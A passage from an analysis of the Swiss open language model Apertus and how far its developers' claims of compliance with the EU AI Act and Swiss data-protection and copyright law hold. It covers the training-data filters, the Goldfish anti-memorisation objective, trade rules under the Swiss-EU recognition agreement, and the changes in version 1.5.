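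The reason is the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU, which covers about two-thirds of their trade in industrial goods by value. Many products need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet safety rules, before anyone can sell them. Where the two sides accept each other's technical rules as equivalent, a Swiss body can assess a product once under Swiss rules, and the manufacturer can sell it in both markets.

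BAKOM found that the AI Act affects products containing AI in 12 of the agreement's 20 sectors: machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, protective equipment, toys, medical devices, telecommunications equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, vehicles, farm and forestry tractors, and cableways.

The agreement does not cover the Act's requirements for AI. BAKOM therefore expected exporters of products with high-risk AI to need a second conformity assessment, from a body in the EU. They would also have to appoint an EU representative for the AI part and put the importer's address on the packaging.

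BAKOM expected all this from August 2027. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has moved the date to August 2028 and made a second outside assessment less certain. According to one of its recitals, a product does not need an outside assessment just because it contains high-risk AI. Manufacturers can still follow harmonised technical standards instead if the law for that product allows it.

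The Act's high-risk requirements will also no longer apply directly to machinery. The EU will instead write them into its Machinery Regulation, according to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. It must do so by 2 August 2028, according to Eurogip, a French occupational safety body. Eurogip expects that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The high-risk rules already applied to vehicles and tractors only indirectly, so they now apply directly in nine of BAKOM's 12 sectors.

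The problem for Swiss machine makers is now mostly the MRA itself. Once the EU adds AI requirements to its machinery rules, Switzerland will have to match them, and both sides will have to update the agreement. BAKOM warned that the EU might refuse.

The EU has already refused to update the agreement for medical devices. Switzerland passed rules equivalent to the new EU ones that took effect in May 2021, but the EU refused because talks on its wider relationship with Switzerland had stalled. Swiss manufacturers have since needed a representative in the EU and an assessment by a body there. The AI Act adds requirements to this process. The amendment may ease the burden a little, since it lets some bodies that already assess such products also assess their AI for a transitional period.

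To avoid the new barriers, Switzerland would need equivalent product rules and an extended agreement with the EU. It could change its rules for lifts or toys, for example, without passing an AI Act. The extension depends on the EU, and BAKOM thought it possible in 2028 at the earliest, once a broader package of Swiss-EU treaties is in force.

Nobody knows how much the barriers would cost. BAKOM sent companies a questionnaire about the Act's effects but received very few answers, probably because the companies had no experience with the Act yet. The EU is the main market for Swiss AI products and services, so even a modest cost per product could amount to a large total.

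None of this affects Apertus as a download, because the agreement deals with conformity assessments and a general-purpose model does not need one before its release. The provider carries out its duties itself, and the Commission, the only supervisor of such models, can check afterwards. The agreement would matter if a Swiss manufacturer built Apertus into a medical device, because the device would need the same assessment as any competitor's, despite the model's open licence.

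## What Apertus does to comply, and how far the claim holds

The developers of Apertus went well beyond the copyright policy and data summary that EU law requires, partly with Swiss law in mind and partly by choice. Most of the evidence comes from their own technical report, by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, but they also published the code and data lists that let others check it.

### From web pages to training data

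The developers trained Apertus only on data that anyone can download, mostly web text from public collections such as FineWeb. For computer code, they used only files under permissive licences, which allow commercial reuse. They applied a similar rule to the example conversations used to turn the raw model into a chatbot, dropping datasets with non-commercial, share-alike or unclear licences. In a trial on the smaller model, licence filtering lowered the average score on 13 benchmarks by about 6% and roughly halved one score on a test of general knowledge.

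An openly accessible newspaper article still belongs to someone, and it may name people who never wanted to appear in it. The developers write that they filtered the corpus for copyrighted material, but this overstates what they did with web text. They removed sites whose owners object to AI crawlers but kept copyrighted pages from other sites.

Large text collections combine crawls from many years, and their makers usually respect a site's robots.txt file only as it stood on the day of the crawl. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 would stay in the collection. The Apertus team took the million web domains that contributed the most English text and the million that contributed the most text in other languages, then fetched each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team removed all the site's pages, back to 2013. This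 removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

The team did not check smaller sites outside the two rankings, and it treated a missing file as permission. A robots.txt file also records only the site owner's wishes, so a novelist whose chapter someone has pasted into a forum has no say over the forum's file. The law firm Vischer, two of whose lawyers advised the Apertus project, doubts that legal protection can reliably stop copies of articles from appearing on other freely accessible sites. In the developers' defence, robots.txt works for millions of sites at once, which asking each owner would not. They also applied it more strictly than it had been applied in the collections they started from. But the 8% covers only robots.txt refusals on large sites, and the true share of unwilling authors is probably higher.

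The developers used search patterns to find three kinds of personal data (email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers) and replaced them with neutral markers. They skipped mathematical texts and code because the patterns produced too many false matches there. The filter catches only the easiest cases, and names, home addresses and medical details stayed in. Removing every name would have ruined the data, since a useful model has to know who wrote *Heidi*.

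Finally, the team trained classifiers to recognise toxic text in nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. The training data covers 1,811 languages, so most languages had no such filter.

### The Goldfish objective

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. The training software measures how wrong the predictions are, a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. If a passage comes up often enough, the model may learn to recite it, which can infringe copyright or expose personal data. The Goldfish objective leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the loss:

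loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives the correct token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 0 for a token the software omits and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. A 500-token passage has about ten of these gaps. The model has to guess at each one when reciting the passage, and a wrong guess tends to make the text that follows diverge from the original.

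The gaps must fall in the same places every time, or the model would learn the missing tokens on a later pass. The software therefore uses the 50 tokens before each token to decide whether to leave it out, so repeated text gets the same gaps.

To test for memorisation, the developers added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, to the training data, repeating each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the trained models the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the original's. When the larger model chose its words with some randomness, it scored 0.175 on passages it had never seen and 0.180 on those it had seen 128 times. This result is better evidence than the one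 from always choosing the most likely word, because the model then often repeated itself, which can hide memorisation.

Apertus did memorise some texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts also appear all over the web in slightly different versions. Even a different line break changes the 50 tokens and moves the gaps, so the model learns from one copy what another leaves out.

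Shakespeare is out of copyright, but song lyrics and news agency reports circulate in the same way, and the Gutenberg test provides little evidence about them. The test also measured only word-for-word recall, but a model can reveal where someone works without reproducing any sentence from its training data.

### What the law requires and what it does not

Some people will ask the developers to delete information about them after the model is released. Removing one person's details from billions of parameters is hard, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The developers therefore offer a file, based on deletion requests, that filters personal data out of the model's answers. They advise users to download a new version of the file every six months. The information stays in the model, and the filter helps only if whoever runs the model installs it.

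With the first release, the developers published the weights (the trained parameters), intermediate versions, training code, scripts for rebuilding the data, and documentation based on the EU's template. Relatively little of this was compulsory:

| Step | Legal duty |
|---|---|
| Using only openly available sources | Partly required: the Swiss research exception and EU rules on data mining both need lawful access |
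| Excluding restrictive licences | Mostly voluntary for text, but probably necessary for code under Swiss law |
| Respecting opt-outs | Required for the EU copyright policy; unclear under Swiss law |
| Applying new opt-outs to old crawls | Unclear, since the developers made their own copies after many of the sites had opted out |
| Masking personal data | Supports compliance with the FADP, which prescribes no particular method |
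| Filtering toxic text | Voluntary |
| Goldfish objective | Voluntary, but lowers the risk of unlawful output |
| Output filter | A partial answer to deletion rights under the FADP |
| Public summary of training data | Required by the EU AI Act |
| Publishing weights, architecture and usage information | A condition of the EU's open-source exemption |
| Publishing training code, data scripts and intermediate versions | Voluntary |

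### Swiss law on training data

The FADP does not mention AI, but it applies whenever someone handles information about an identifiable person, even if that information is public. Collecting web pages for training can easily involve such information. Under Article 30, a private company does not normally infringe people's rights by using what they have made public themselves, such as their own blog posts, unless they have expressly objected. This rule does not cover what other people have posted about them.

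Different rules apply to ETH Zurich and EPFL because they are federal institutions. Federal bodies generally need a legal basis to process personal data, but Article 39 makes this easier for research that is not about particular people. Training a language model fits that description quite well, since the developers want to learn how language works rather than study individuals. But Article 39 also requires federal bodies to anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows and to publish results in a form that identifies nobody. A public model that can answer questions about named people is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

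Copyright law is even less settled. Article 24d of the Copyright Act allows copying for scientific research if a technical process requires the copies and the researcher has lawful access to the works. In slides published by the research library Lib4RI, David Rosenthal, a lawyer at Vischer, argues that the exception suits language model training, even for commercial purposes. The exception does not cover software, so the permissive licences for code matter more than they might seem to. EU law, by contrast, lets rightholders opt out of data mining unless it is for academic research.

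If Rosenthal is right, Swiss law did not require the developers to respect most opt-outs. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, however, some Swiss authors think that copying works for training could infringe copyright, while others think it cannot, because no human perceives the work in the process. The firm knew of no pending Swiss case that could decide the matter. The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property's *Copyright issues relating to the training and use of artificial intelligence* explains that even if the training was lawful, the user or provider may have a copyright problem if a protected work is recognisable in the model's output.

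For a full legal assessment, Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer readers to *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* by Rosenthal and Veraldi (2025), two lawyers who are also listed as advisers to Apertus. Their firm, Vischer, summarised the analysis in English in *AI training* (2025) and concluded that Switzerland "seems to be a good place for training an LLM". The analysis is therefore the project's own legal advice rather than an outside opinion, though that doesn't make it wrong, and few people know the subject better.

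Parliament may change the law before a court interprets it. In December 2024, Petra Gössi of the Council of States, Parliament's smaller chamber, submitted a motion that would require rightholders' explicit consent before anyone trains generative AI on their works. It would also stop providers of publicly available AI from relying on the research exception. According to the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer, the National Council adopted an amended version on 16 September 2025, two weeks after Apertus was released. The media bill that Parliament sent back to the government could bring further changes.

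The original version of Gössi's proposal would be a serious problem for future versions of Apertus, because it would require explicit permission, and the developers' method assumes permission unless someone objects.

### What changed with Apertus 1.5

The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They trained the existing models further so that the models could also process images and audio, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. By the rule of thumb, this adds roughly 8 × 10²³ operations to the larger model's training, and its total very likely remains below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

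*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same licence rules and approach to opt-outs as before. The opt-out approach works much less well for images. One source is MINT-1T, a public collection of web pages with pictures. Removing the sites known to refuse AI crawlers shrank it by about 2%. Keeping only sites in the developers' robots.txt database would have shrunk it by about 96%. The developers therefore used most of the collection without knowing what the sites' owners wanted. Some other image datasets record only where a picture is stored and not the page it came from, so the developers could not apply the filter to them at all.

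The developers removed personal data only from text. For images and audio, they relied largely on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers had done. Photographs of recognisable people and recordings of recognisable voices are personal data under the FADP, so this part of the data protection work is weaker than in the first version. The developers kept the Goldfish objective and extended it to images and audio, but their report has no section on memorisation tests like the one in the version 1.0 report.

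In September 2026 the developers also agreed with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, to use feedback that users of its AI assistant Lumo consent to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

The developers improved the documentation by publishing, alongside the public summary, a document on transparency and copyright based on the EU's voluntary code of practice. They also list every dataset with its version and licence. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the models, which gives the developers a way to send users updates. Swiss researchers can also use Apertus 1.5 through a service that CSCS now runs for its users and the country's academic community, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026).

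### The claim and the outside checks

In their launch press release, the developers wrote that they had built Apertus with "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. This phrase means they considered the law, but it does not commit them to having met every requirement.

*Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, a newsletter item on DeepLearning.AI's forum, went further and described the open documentation as "ensuring compliance" with Swiss and EU rules. Documentation can't ensure compliance, because a developer can fully document a dataset that is unlawful.

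But the developers encouraged the stronger reading. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that they designed their filters to make the models comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act. The project's website for version 1.0, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". The developers have since become more cautious, even though they now publish more evidence. On the site for version 1.5, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, the heading is "Responsible at Scale", and the text below it no longer mentions the Act. Xu and colleagues describe their practices and documents but say they make "no claim about their legal sufficiency".

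The most relevant outside check is *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment in which the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin graded the public summary of training data. The grades include a C and a C+. The reviewers noted that the developers declare the use of crawlers but give no further details about how they used them. A site owner would need those details to find out whether the developers ignored a refusal. For version 1.5, the developers downloaded images from their original addresses, which generated enough traffic to cause problems. At one point, repeated requests to blocked destinations led internet providers to blacklist an address that CSCS shares with other projects.

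Three other assessments of Apertus looked at different questions, and none amounts to a legal audit. heise online's *Apertus tested* counted it among the few models that are as transparent as possible about their data, but found that it could not compete with the best. Before version 1.5 was released, 15 organisations tested whether it was ready for use, which is mainly a technical question. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

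The strength of the compliance claim therefore depends on the law. It is plausible under the EU AI Act, because the developers have a copyright policy and a public summary, and the missing crawler details look like a defect they could fix. Under the FADP, they have taken real precautions, but names in the text, unfiltered images and an optional output filter leave several grounds for a challenge. It is too early to say whether Apertus complies with Swiss copyright law, because it is still unclear what the law requires.

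### Apertus and the federal aims

The February 2025 decision did not shape the first version's main data rules. The team applied opt-outs as they stood in January 2025, and Rosenthal and Veraldi published their analysis on 3 February, nine days before the Federal Council decided. Apertus is also not clearly a product of federal AI policy. The project has public funding, including a grant from CSCS, but the acknowledgements for version 1.5 list no federal department. The best-known government user is the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

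Apertus has a mixed record on innovation, one of the three aims that the Federal Council adopted. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) counted more than four million downloads and found weaknesses on key tasks, but also real uses. A Basel newsroom, for instance, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Large companies have other options, and UBS was already using products from OpenAI and Microsoft when Apertus came out, according to The Decoder. Compliance probably explains only a small part of the performance gap between Apertus and the leading commercial models, since even the 6% loss from licence filtering is small by comparison.

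On fundamental rights, Apertus gives website owners more control than most models do, but authors without a website have little, and nobody gets paid. Version 1.5 made some progress on bias. The larger model's score on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes where higher is better, rose from 68.6 to 80.5, but the smaller model gained only about two points.

Openness should help most with public trust, because anyone who doubts the developers can inspect their work. But most people will judge Apertus by its answers. In one test of short factual questions, the smaller version 1.5 model gave false answers about 72% of the time and the larger one about 60%, slightly worse than its predecessor. A false answer about a real person is also a data protection problem, because the FADP requires anyone who processes personal data to make sure it is accurate.
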